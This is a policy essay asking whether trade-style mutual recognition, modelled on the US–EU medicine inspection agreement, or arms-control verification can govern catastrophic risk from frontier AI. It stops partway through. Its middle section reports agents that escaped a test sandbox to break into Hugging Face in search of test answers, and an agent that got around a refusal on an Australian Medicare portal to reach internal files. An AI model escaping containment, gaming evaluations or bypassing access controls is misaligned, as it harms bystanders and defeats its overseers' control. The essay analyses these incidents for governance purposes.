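# Can Trade-Style Regulatory Tools Govern Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI?

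## Trade tools and arms control: what each was built to do

Harmonization, equivalence and mutual recognition are the main methods governments use in trade policy to lower the cost of having different rules for the same product, and they apply to goods such as food, machinery and medicines. In arms control, states that distrust one another accept limits on their weapons and check that the others respect them. People who want international rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, have borrowed from both. A proposal to align AI standards with an ally draws on trade policy, while a proposal to inspect foreign data centres draws on arms control. The two practices differ in why a state joins, what it has to reveal, and what it loses if a partner breaks its word.

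### Four ways of handling different product rules

Two countries might both want electric kettles that do not electrocute people. One requires a certain thickness of insulation, the other requires a cut-out switch, and each wants its own laboratory to test the kettles. A manufacturer that sells in both countries then pays for two designs and two rounds of tests.

The two governments can harmonize by adopting the same rule or technical standard. They can also keep separate rules, and one government may accept kettles that comply with the other's rule if it decides that rule achieves the same level of protection. Trade lawyers call this equivalence, and a government can grant it without getting anything in return.

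Mutual recognition is an agreement between two or more states to accept each other's rules, or to accept each other's tests and certificates without repeating them. The tests, inspections and certificates that show a product or firm meets a rule are together called conformity assessment. If states recognize each other's rules, a kettle that is legal in one country is legal in the other. If they recognize only each other's tests, a laboratory in the exporting country checks the kettle against the importing country's insulation rule, and the importing country gives up only the repeat test. APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, sees the main benefit of mutual recognition as less duplication without any need to agree on common rules.

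Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have made commitments on all of these, some stronger than others. For products in general, the commitments are in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). To promote harmonization, Article 2.4 requires members that need a technical regulation to base it on the relevant international standard where one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The commitment on equivalence is weaker. Article 2.7 requires members only to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations, and only if they are satisfied that those regulations fulfil the objectives of their own. Under Article 6, which covers conformity assessment, members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. They may first want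 to satisfy themselves that the foreign testing bodies are competent and will remain so. The same article encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

A separate WTO text, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), covers food safety and animal and plant disease and imposes a stricter duty. Under Article 4, an importing state must accept a different foreign measure as equivalent if the exporting state objectively demonstrates that it achieves the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporter must open its facilities to inspection and testing on request. In practice, governments grant equivalence sparingly, and WTO members complained about this in their 2020 review of the agreement.

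Under each of these provisions, the importing state must consider evidence about foreign rules and tests, but it does not have to lower its own level of protection in order to trade.

### A worked example: inspecting medicine factories

Medicines show how much work recognition takes. American and European regulators require manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the controls over raw materials, procedures and laboratories that keep a medicine's identity, strength and purity constant. They enforce it by inspecting factories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States; in the European Union, national authorities do it and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them. American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year even when it had a strong record, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement*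 (2023).

The US and the EU first agreed to recognize each other's inspections in 1998 but never fully carried out the agreement. *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a news item from an industry training body, attributes this to differences between the two legal systems. Sharing inspection reports was also difficult because they contain trade secrets. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share some of these secrets with foreign governments without first asking the company, provided the FDA certified that the foreign government could protect them and obtained its written promise to do so. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe the EU's audits of its national inspectorates. In early 2017 the two sides signed a rewritten annex to the 1998 agreement, which was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Decision No 1/2017* (2017).

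What each side then assessed was the other side's inspectors. It did not assess the medicines. Both applied the same seven criteria, among them the legal power to inspect, proper handling of conflicts of interest, sufficient resources, and trained staff who can spot practices that may harm patients. The EU had a single body to judge. It audited the FDA and compared American legal requirements with its own, and it finished in mid-2017. The FDA had 28 national authorities to judge, because each member state applies EU law with some discretion of its own. For each authority it wanted:

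- the report of an audit that FDA staff had had the chance to observe;
- four inspection reports, with the training files of the inspectors who had done the work;
- written procedures for training inspectors and for finalizing reports;
- a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, signed by one of the authority's principals;
- an inventory of the factories under the authority's jurisdiction.

The audits covered 78 indicators. An authority did not need identical procedures to pass, but its system had to be comparable enough that the other side could judge from its reports whether a factory met the other side's law.

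Recognition could start only once the FDA had approved eight authorities. It had approved exactly eight by the planned date, 1 November 2017, and it approved the last of the 28, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. Under the annex, the whole arrangement would have lapsed four days later if the FDA had left any properly documented assessment unfinished. Full recognition came almost five years after the first invitation to watch an audit and 21 years after the original agreement, even though the two sides are allies whose quality standards the FDA calls essentially harmonized. The FDA did not finish assessing the European veterinary authorities until 29 May 2026, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) from EMA, the coordinating agency.

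Recognition under the annex is narrow. Each side relies on the facts in the other's inspection documents but draws its own conclusions and takes its own enforcement action. An EU statement of non-compliance takes a factory's products off the European market, whereas an FDA warning letter is an advisory notice. European importers no longer have to retest human medicines made in the United States if the manufacturer tested them there and sends a certificate with each batch. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a new medicine. Recognition covers routine surveillance inspections, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, and the FDA recognizes the Maltese and Slovak authorities for only part of the range of human medicines. Human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines were still outside the arrangement in June 2026.

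Each side can also still act alone. It may reject a particular report if it sees inconsistencies or has evidence of a quality problem, but it must give its reasons. It may send its own inspectors to a factory on the other's territory after written notice, although both sides expect this to be rare. It may also suspend its recognition of an authority. An alert system reports defects and recalls, and the FDA requires each European authority to be audited again every five to six years.

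### What the medicine arrangement takes for granted

As the arrangement's designers intended, inspectors no longer routinely repeat each other's visits and can spend the time on riskier factories elsewhere. EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* describes such deals as trade agreements that aim to ease market access, meaning permission to sell in a jurisdiction. Their success depends on several conditions so ordinary in the medicine trade that nobody needed to write them down.

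Trade tools were built to address harm that arrives with an imported product. A badly made American tablet can injure a patient in Europe only if it is shipped there, so European inspectors have no reason to inspect a factory that supplies only Americans. The WTO's food and disease rules likewise cover only measures that protect life and health within the importing state's territory.

When an alert comes in about dangerous tablets, the importing authority can refuse a consignment at the border, halt distribution or order a recall. Tablets do not copy themselves, so each box that officials seize reduces the danger.

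The tests are mature. Inspectors know what a contaminated filling line looks like, and more than 50 authorities belong to the scheme that the audit indicators come from. Two inspectors may still report different things about the same factory, but the FDA attributes this to what each happened to see that day, and the regulators can discuss the differences. Vaccines and plasma products, which still await a decision, are biologically complex, as are the gene and cell therapies outside the arrangement's scope. This suggests, but does not prove, that regulators extend recognition last to the products that are hardest to inspect.

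Both sides want the product to be safe. American regulators keep American factories clean because Americans take the same pills. The annex guards against inspectors with a financial interest in a factory and authorities that lack money or skill. Its drafters had no reason to plan for a government that wants its factories to produce dangerous medicine and hides the evidence.

A state can also withdraw its acceptance without serious harm. If the FDA stopped accepting a European authority's inspections, it would have to send its own inspectors again, which would take time and travel. Patients would lose little in the meantime, because the FDA never gave up its power over what enters the American market.

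### Reciprocal limits and verification

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which both renounced all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Neither would have scrapped all its missiles of this kind alone. The ban was a reciprocal obligation, a limit that each party accepts because the others accept it too. Neither country would have been satisfied with the other's certificate that the missiles were gone, so each sent inspectors to the other's territory to check the declared numbers and watch crews destroy the missiles. This is verification, the collection of evidence, independent of a party's word, that the party is keeping its obligation.

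Mutual recognition is also partly reciprocal, so it is easy to confuse with arms control. The FDA accepts European inspection reports partly because Europeans accept American ones. But the FDA's duty to inspect does not depend on the EU. If the EU stopped inspecting its factories, the FDA would still inspect American ones, because American patients would need it just as much. In the missile treaty, each state's duty to keep the ban depended on its rival keeping it too, because a state that complied alone would have ended up weaker than if it had never signed.

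Arms control therefore starts from different assumptions than medicines regulation. The parties are rivals, and each suspects that the other would take an advantage if it could. They are exposed to each other whether they trade or not, because a missile can reach a country without its permission. Each also has an incentive to cheat, since a hidden missile gives the greatest advantage when the other side has destroyed its own. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile, which Russia denied. When the FDA doubts a foreign inspectorate, it can inspect the factory itself, but the United States had no comparable way to protect itself from a banned missile on Russian soil. It could only build its own missiles, improve its defences, or persuade Russia to remove the missile.

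*International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that national rules cannot suffice, because no country has a monopoly on AI development and governments that fear falling behind will hesitate to impose strict rules alone. It discusses agreements under which countries develop AI safely and prove to one another that they comply. One version rewards certified countries with market access, so a proposal can combine verification from arms control with an incentive from trade.

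### Frontier models and the stages of their life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the set of frontier models changes as newer models overtake older ones. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 policy paper that did much to spread the term, instead defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Under the first definition, a frontier model might be harmless, and someone has to test it to find out.

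To make such a model, a developer assembles a very large body of text, computer code and other data, and runs a training programme over it for weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The programme adjusts the model's parameters, a huge set of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding useful answers and successful work on tasks such as programming. The finished model is stored as a set of computer files that hold the parameters. Engineers cannot simply read the model's abilities from these files, so the developer and outside testers probe it with questions, tasks and simulated attacks.

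From then on the model can lead several kinds of life, and often more than one at once.

Internal use means the developer runs the model inside its own organization, for instance to write software or to help with research on the next model. It involves no sale. It can begin before any customer has access to the model, and some models are only ever used internally.

Most commercial models reach the public as a service. The parameters stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, change the model or switch it off. This arrangement fits awkwardly within trade law because the definitions in the WTO's TBT Agreement cover products and their production methods but not services.

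A developer may instead publish a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and modify it, including by training away its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies.

Most harm from AI models is ordinary product harm, such as wrong medical advice, a biased loan decision or faulty code. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass casualties, very large economic damage or the loss of human control over AI. A model might help a small group make a pathogen, carry out cyberattacks against power grids and hospitals, or pursue aims its developer did not intend and get around attempts to stop it. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three features that make such dangers hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, it is difficult to rule out misuse once people can use a model, and it is difficult to stop capabilities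 from spreading. A pill has none of these features, because its maker knows what is in it, a patient cannot turn it into something else, and a rival firm needs a factory to copy it.

Missiles are not a perfect match either. They belong to governments, inspectors can count them, and they have no everyday commercial use. Frontier models belong mostly to private companies, which earn money from the same capabilities that cause concern, and their home governments may want those capabilities for their own armed forces and intelligence services. Hybrids such as export control regimes and the Basel standards for banks fall between the medicine arrangement and the missile treaty. In these, states coordinate national rules against a shared danger without inspecting one another as enemies do.

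A government worried about a foreign frontier model could try to treat it as the FDA treats a European medicine factory. It would examine the other country's assessors, rely on their findings, and keep the power to refuse the product. If it concluded that refusing the product would not protect it, it could instead seek limits on what the developer does in its home country and accept equal limits on its own developers in return. Whether the first approach is enough or the second is needed depends on the catastrophic risk, the stage of the model's life, and the states involved.

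## Where the harm falls: imported products versus risks that cross borders without trade

The FDA can protect buyers of foreign tablets by refusing a shipment. This works because the government with the strongest interest in the buyers' safety can also stop the sale.

Suppose a chemical plant drains its waste into a river that flows into the next country. The people downstream are bystanders, harmed by a business they took no part in. They may never have bought anything the plant makes, and if their government banned its products, the water would be just as dirty. A rule that protects them has to change what happens at the plant.

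The downstream government is in a weak position. It can make a seller who wants its approval submit test results and wait for a decision, but the operator of an upstream plant needs nothing from it and sends it nothing. The upstream government can inspect the plant, but its own economy pays for the precautions while foreigners get much of the benefit. A precaution might cost $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected damage, only $5 billion of it at home. The world would gain, but a government that counts only its own citizens' losses would reject it. The gap between national and global benefit is narrower if the danger could also kill many of the upstream country's own people, as a worldwide AI catastrophe would, but the government still weighs only its own country's share of the harm.

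The usual trade remedy is also unavailable for risks that cross borders without trade. If a trading partner cheats, a state can close its market to that partner and keep trading with the others. But a state that responds to another state's carelessness by becoming careless itself endangers everybody, including its own citizens.

### Four routes into a country that never admitted the model

Frontier AI resembles the tablets in some respects and the chemical plant in others. A foreign model could harm a state in any of four ways, even if the state had refused the model or never heard of it.

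Someone abroad can use the model against the country, for example as a paying customer of an AI service in a third state or by downloading a tool for free. In November 2026, American newspapers reported that hackers had entered unclassified computer systems of the CIA and at least two other US intelligence agencies. Unnamed officials believe the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer made public in July and originally designed to help with defence, according to WPXI's summary of the reporting, *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). The attribution may change, but if it is right, an American ban on importing Artex would not have stopped hackers outside the United States.

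A foreign government or a criminal group can also steal the files that hold a model's parameters. The thieves can then run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and may use it to attack countries that have had no dealings with the developer. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* carried a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices said staff had warned for years about controls so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive technical information with relative ease. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The alleged offense is eavesdropping, not theft of a model's parameters, but it bears on how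 well a laboratory can keep secrets from a determined insider.

If the developer publishes a model's parameters, no one needs to steal them. A country can forbid its residents to download an open-weight model, but it cannot delete the copies that people run elsewhere. The developer decides once, under the law of its home state, and the decision affects every other country. Some of those countries benefit because their companies and universities get a capable model they can run on their own computers.

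The remaining route involves no thief or attacker. Developers increasingly run models as agents, connecting them to software tools and letting them carry out tasks over many steps. During a test or in internal use, an agent may do something its developer did not intend, and if it can reach the internet, it can reach computers in any country. Until 2026 this risk was mostly hypothetical.

### The incidents of June and July 2026

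Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an intrusion into part of its internal systems. The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. A system of AI agents carried out the whole operation over a weekend, and the log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

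It did not know whose model had done this, or whether the intruder had defeated a commercial service's safeguards or used an open-weight model that never had any. To a victim, the four routes can look much the same.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been internally testing its models' hacking ability and had reduced their usual refusals to measure the most they could do. The test environment gave them no direct access to the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. The agents had also entered four accounts at four other online services.

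OpenAI's later technical report showed that the company had missed several signs of trouble before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face was a bystander to the test, but both companies are American, so in principle one government had authority over both.

That was not true of a case that came to light when OpenAI reviewed its agents' earlier activity. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent running on an unreleased model was researching public spending on medicine when it visited a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The site refused it certain information, but the agent found a way around the refusal and gained access to internal files as well as public ones.

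OpenAI said the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence the agent had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". The incident may be the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

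Australia learned of it slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security staff saw it in a daily check of the inbox.
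- On 15 September, they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

The email came twelve weeks after the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where the company said the breaches had happened while it was evaluating the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian federal and state websites. By 26 September it had also notified more than 100 organizations worldwide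 of what it calls misaligned agent activity, meaning actions that nobody at the company intended, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Neither incident came near a catastrophe, and neither is much evidence of how likely one is, but they show that the fourth route exists. Australians use OpenAI's products, and their government could have required approval of each one before it went on sale. That would not have stopped the June breach, because the model was not on sale. American and European medicine inspectors have an alert system for defects and recalls, whereas Services Australia had a public inbox and depended on the developer to write to it. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the government has since proposed safety duties for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. The proposal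 would use access to the Australian market to influence what companies do outside it.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

How much protection a state gets from other states' care depends on how their separate efforts combine. The standard account comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it, such as a sea wall or clean air. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available to the group is simply the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other possibilities, and Hirshleifer (1985) restated the weakest-link formula in a short correction. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of the n members and X is the amount everyone gets, the three rules are:

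- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Greenhouse gas cuts follow the sum rule, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions and a tonne cut anywhere counts the same. A sea wall maintained in stretches by several landowners is a weakest-link case, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch and raising any other stretch doesn't help. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot case, because one successful mission saves everybody and a second, weaker one adds nothing.

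Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applies the same scheme to global public goods, whose benefits reach all countries. One state or a small group can supply a best-shot good. A weakest-link good depends on the states that contribute least, and a sum good depends on the combined efforts of all states. Disease eradication is the usual example of a weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to the others.

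Barrett also separates agreements about what states ought to do, such as common standards, from agreements about what they ought not to do, which he calls mutual restraint. The distinction matters for trade tools because a government usually has its own commercial reasons to follow a common standard once most countries have adopted it. Restraint is harder to sustain, because each government may gain by doing what the agreement forbids while the others hold back.

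The rules also differ in how strongly they tempt members to free ride, or leave the work to others. In theory, the temptation is smallest under a weakest-link rule, where a member who shirks lowers the total for everyone, himself included, and greatest under a best-shot rule, where each member hopes someone else will make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* tested this with participants who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction for all three rules. But these were experimental games, and a developer that gains a commercial or military lead by skipping precautions has a reason to shirk that the theory leaves out.

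### Ten developers

A small example shows which rule fits frontier AI. Suppose ten developers in various countries each carry a 1% chance per year of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If each developer's failures are independent of the others', the chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe is the chance that the first developer avoids one, multiplied by the chance that the second does, and so on. With p₁ to pₙ for the developers' individual risks, the total risk P is:

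P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For ten developers at 1% this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Changing the assumptions gives the following totals.

| Situation | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Ten developers at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Nine halve their risk to 0.5%, one stays at 1% | 5.4% |
| Nine stay at 1%, one rises to 10% | 17.8% |
| Nine halve their risk to 0.5%, one rises to 10% | 14.0% |
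| Twenty developers at 1% each | 18.2% |

A government that hosts none of the ten developers and worries about the one at 10% could examine that developer's model and block its import if it fails. This would protect the country's consumers from a bad product. But if the danger comes from stolen parameters or from an agent that escapes during a test, the total risk of catastrophe stays at 17.8%.

This is only partly a weakest-link problem, the common name for a situation in which everyone's safety depends mostly on the least careful participant. If safety depended entirely on the least careful developer, the nine careful ones would achieve nothing by improving further, but in the example they lower the total risk from 17.8% to 14.0%. Cutting any developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.8 to 0.9 points. The careless developer matters most because it has the most risk to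 cut.

The riskiest developer determines nearly all of the total risk only if it is far worse than the rest. If one developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and nine others have a 0.1% chance each, the total risk is 50.4%, and making the nine perfectly safe would lower it only to 50%.

So accident risks combine much more like a sum, which encourages free-riding. If one of the original ten developers halves its risk and the others do nothing, the total risk falls only from 9.6% to 9.1%. That developer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the entire world.

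The calculation assumes that developers fail independently. If all ten developers relied on the same faulty safety technique and failed together, the total risk would be closer to 1% than to 9.6%, and fixing the problem at one developer would hardly reduce it.

It also assumes that nobody chooses where the failure will happen, but thieves and malicious users do. A government that wants to steal a frontier model can target the least secure of the developers whose models are good enough, and someone who wants help with a pathogen can try one service after another until one answers. Nine developers with excellent safeguards offer little protection if the tenth has poor safeguards and a model about as capable. Theft and misuse therefore come much closer to Hirshleifer's minimum rule than accidents do. So does publication, because one developer that publishes a dangerous model undoes the caution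 of all the others that withheld theirs.

In the last row of the table, adding ten more developers at 1% raises the total to 18.2%, slightly more than if one of the original ten became ten times as dangerous. Theft or publication of a model can have the same effect, because each group that gets a copy and runs it carelessly adds risk as another developer would.

### What a state can do without the others

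Very few states host frontier developers, and most of the developers are American or Chinese. If the danger comes from a few companies in a few countries, nearly 200 governments do not all need to be equally careful. If one country hosted nine of the ten developers in the example and another hosted the tenth, those two governments could set the rules for all ten.

The concentration of frontier AI developers in a few countries is a good argument against treating the technology like disease eradication, which needs every country's cooperation. But it does little for countries that host no developer. After the Medicare breach, Albanese had Australia's "extreme concern" conveyed to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail, and his government set up a task force. The government could investigate its own systems, but it had no inspectors at OpenAI in San Francisco. The concentration may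 also not last, because theft or publication of the models' parameters would give people in many more countries the same capability.

The strongest case for acting alone concerns defence. A state that can protect itself from others' carelessness might not need them to be careful, and some defences are best-shot goods, which one capable actor can supply to everyone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release (cited in Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). One company did this work with one model, and anyone who updates the browser benefits. A laboratory that develops a vaccine against an engineered virus would provide a similar benefit on a larger scale. Hugging Face's defence also relied partly on a developer in another country. Commercial models refused to process the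 attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

These defences weaken any claim that bystander states are helpless. However, only part of the work is a best shot, because somebody has to install the repair on each computer, just as each country has to get the vaccine into people's arms. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned in June 2026 that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation, and they urged leaders of individual organizations to act (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). The Medicare portal was an old system, and nobody had fixed its weakness.

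Basic precautions seem to reduce the risk from hacking considerably. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also reports that the model often failed to make progress without further human guidance when defenders had divided a network into separate parts. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Australian government has told its agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix neglected basics first. A state can do much of this defence alone.

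That is less reassuring for the other catastrophic risks. Even if a vaccine existed, a fast-spreading pathogen might infect millions before most countries had doses. It is unclear what the equivalent of a software update would be for an AI system that had escaped human control.

The contrast between tablets and rivers can also be exaggerated, because some of the worst harms could arrive with the product. An electricity company might buy a foreign AI agent to run its grid, and the agent might fail and shut the grid down. A resident might use a foreign chatbot to plan an attack inside the country. In both cases the harm follows from a sale to someone in the country, so refusing the model entry would prevent the harm or at least make it harder to cause.

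Suppose that 4 of the careless developer's 10 percentage points came from its sales in one large importing country. By refusing the model, that country would reduce the total risk from 17.8% to about 14.1%, roughly as much as if the nine careful developers halved their risk. The share of real risk that comes through imports is unknown, but it probably grows as companies and governments hand more important work to foreign models. That dependence also makes approval harder to withdraw, since a country whose hospitals rely on a model cannot drop it as easily as the FDA could go back to inspecting factories itself.

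### Which risks an import rule can reach

Sorting risks by how the harm reaches a country shows more clearly whether trade-style tools can govern them than sorting by severity does. A grid failure is a much larger harm than a bad loan decision, but if both come from a model bought from abroad, the same authority can refuse the model in either case.

| Route of harm | Does refusing the model protect the state? | Who can prevent the harm at its source? |
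|---|---|---|
| Errors in a service that residents use | Yes | The importing state, or the developer |
| Failure of a foreign model inside essential services | Yes, if the state acts before it depends on the model | The importing state, or the developer |
| Misuse by a resident | Partly, because the resident may find another model | The service provider, and the importing state's police |
| Misuse from abroad | No | The service provider and its home state, and the state where the attacker lives |
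| Stolen parameters | No | The developer and its home state |
| Published parameters | Hardly, once copies exist | The developer and its home state, before publication |
| An agent's actions during testing or internal use | No | The developer and its home state |

The first two rows fit the importer-protection model, and misuse by a resident fits it in part. For these, a government can ask the questions that the FDA asked about European medicine inspectors, and can still refuse the product if the answers turn out to be wrong. The other four are bystander risks, including the most obvious paths to a catastrophe that nobody in the affected country had a chance to refuse. A state can reduce the damage with its own defences, but only the developer and the governments with power over the people involved can stop the harm at its source.

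One model can be in several rows at once. A state might examine a foreign chatbot, reasonably approve it for its schools, and in the same week suffer a breach by an unreleased version that the developer was testing. Refusing the chatbot would not have prevented the breach. Information about the unreleased version might have helped, because a government that knows what foreign models can do has time to repair its old portals before one of those models breaches them.

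## Accepting another country's safety assessment of a frontier model, step by step

Suppose a developer in country A trains a frontier model called Kestrel, assesses it for catastrophic risk under A's law, and wants to sell access to it in country B. B's regulator could keep Kestrel out of the country's hospitals and power grid by refusing it. The developer asks the regulator to accept the assessment from A instead of ordering a new one.

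The regulator can follow much the same steps as the American and European medicine inspectors. It defines what recognition would cover, compares the two countries' levels of protection, examines the evidence, decides, monitors the results, and keeps a way to withdraw recognition. Under mutual recognition, A would do the same for assessments made in B, but one direction is enough to show the problems with the procedure.

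### What the current rules require

B's regulator would begin by reading A's law. Several jurisdictions now have overlapping rules for the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four measures in all of them. The developer writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will handle severe risks, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses its models for those risks, and takes steps to reduce them.

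California, New York and Illinois have the most similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties do not apply until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The states harmonized their laws by copying one another, without a treaty or a federal statute.

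The table gives the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its size. The number 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵.

| Rules | Who has duties | What the assessment covers | Before or after release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and societal risks such as large-scale manipulation | Before release and throughout the model's life | The developer, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies; the AI Office supervises |
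| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime or cyberattacks without human oversight, evasion of control | A report by the day of release; summaries on internal use about every three months | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | The developer; a new state office receives reports and can make rules |
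| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | The developer, and an independent auditor |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of models at or above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Safety risks, and how the developer reduces them | Throughout the model's life | The developer, which sends its results to the science ministry |
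| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services that can influence public opinion | Training data, security and prohibited content | Before public launch | The provider or an assessor it hires; the cyberspace authorities review the filing |

The EU's Code is voluntary and spells out how a developer can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but its government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

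No official approves a model before release under the American laws. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the developer's disclosures. The developer must explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, follow its own framework, and make no misleading statements about it. If Kestrel complies with such a law, B's regulator learns that the developer has described its precautions honestly, but the precautions could still be poor.

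China does have a pass mark. Under a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and require acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The questions cover prohibited content, from subversion to discrimination. A 90% pass mark would make little sense for questions about building a pathogen, where one helpful answer might be enough to cause a disaster.

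### Defining the scope

The medicine annex could name the products it covers, such as tablets, and the factories that make them. Kestrel is harder to define. Customers use its parameters together with the developer's standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, and perhaps tools such as a web browser. The assessment in A may cover one combination while customers in B receive another, with looser filters for hospital staff or extra tools that a local company has connected.

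A may also have no assessment for B to recognize. If A is California and B is in the EU, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's strictest duties but outside SB 53. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, that about fifteen models were between the two thresholds in May 2026 and only three were above the higher one. Developers often keep training compute secret, so the true numbers may be higher.

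Even when both countries' rules cover the model, they may cover different risks. An assessment under SB 53 need not examine large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code includes. B's regulator could recognize only part of the assessment, accepting the findings on weapons and asking the developer for more information on manipulation. The FDA similarly gives only partial recognition to the Maltese and Slovak inspectorates.

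The foreign assessment could give B information about a developer's internal use of models, which B could not get by testing Kestrel itself. The American laws cover internal use, and large developers must send state authorities regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they run only in-house. B has no inspectors in A and no product to examine at that stage. However, the state authorities would have to be free to share what they receive. New York's office may pass both the summaries and incident reports to other governmental entities (New York State Senate, 2026). California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), names the recipients to whom officials may send incident reports, and they are all American. Medicine inspectors had a similar problem until Congress changed the law in 2012.

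### Comparing levels of protection

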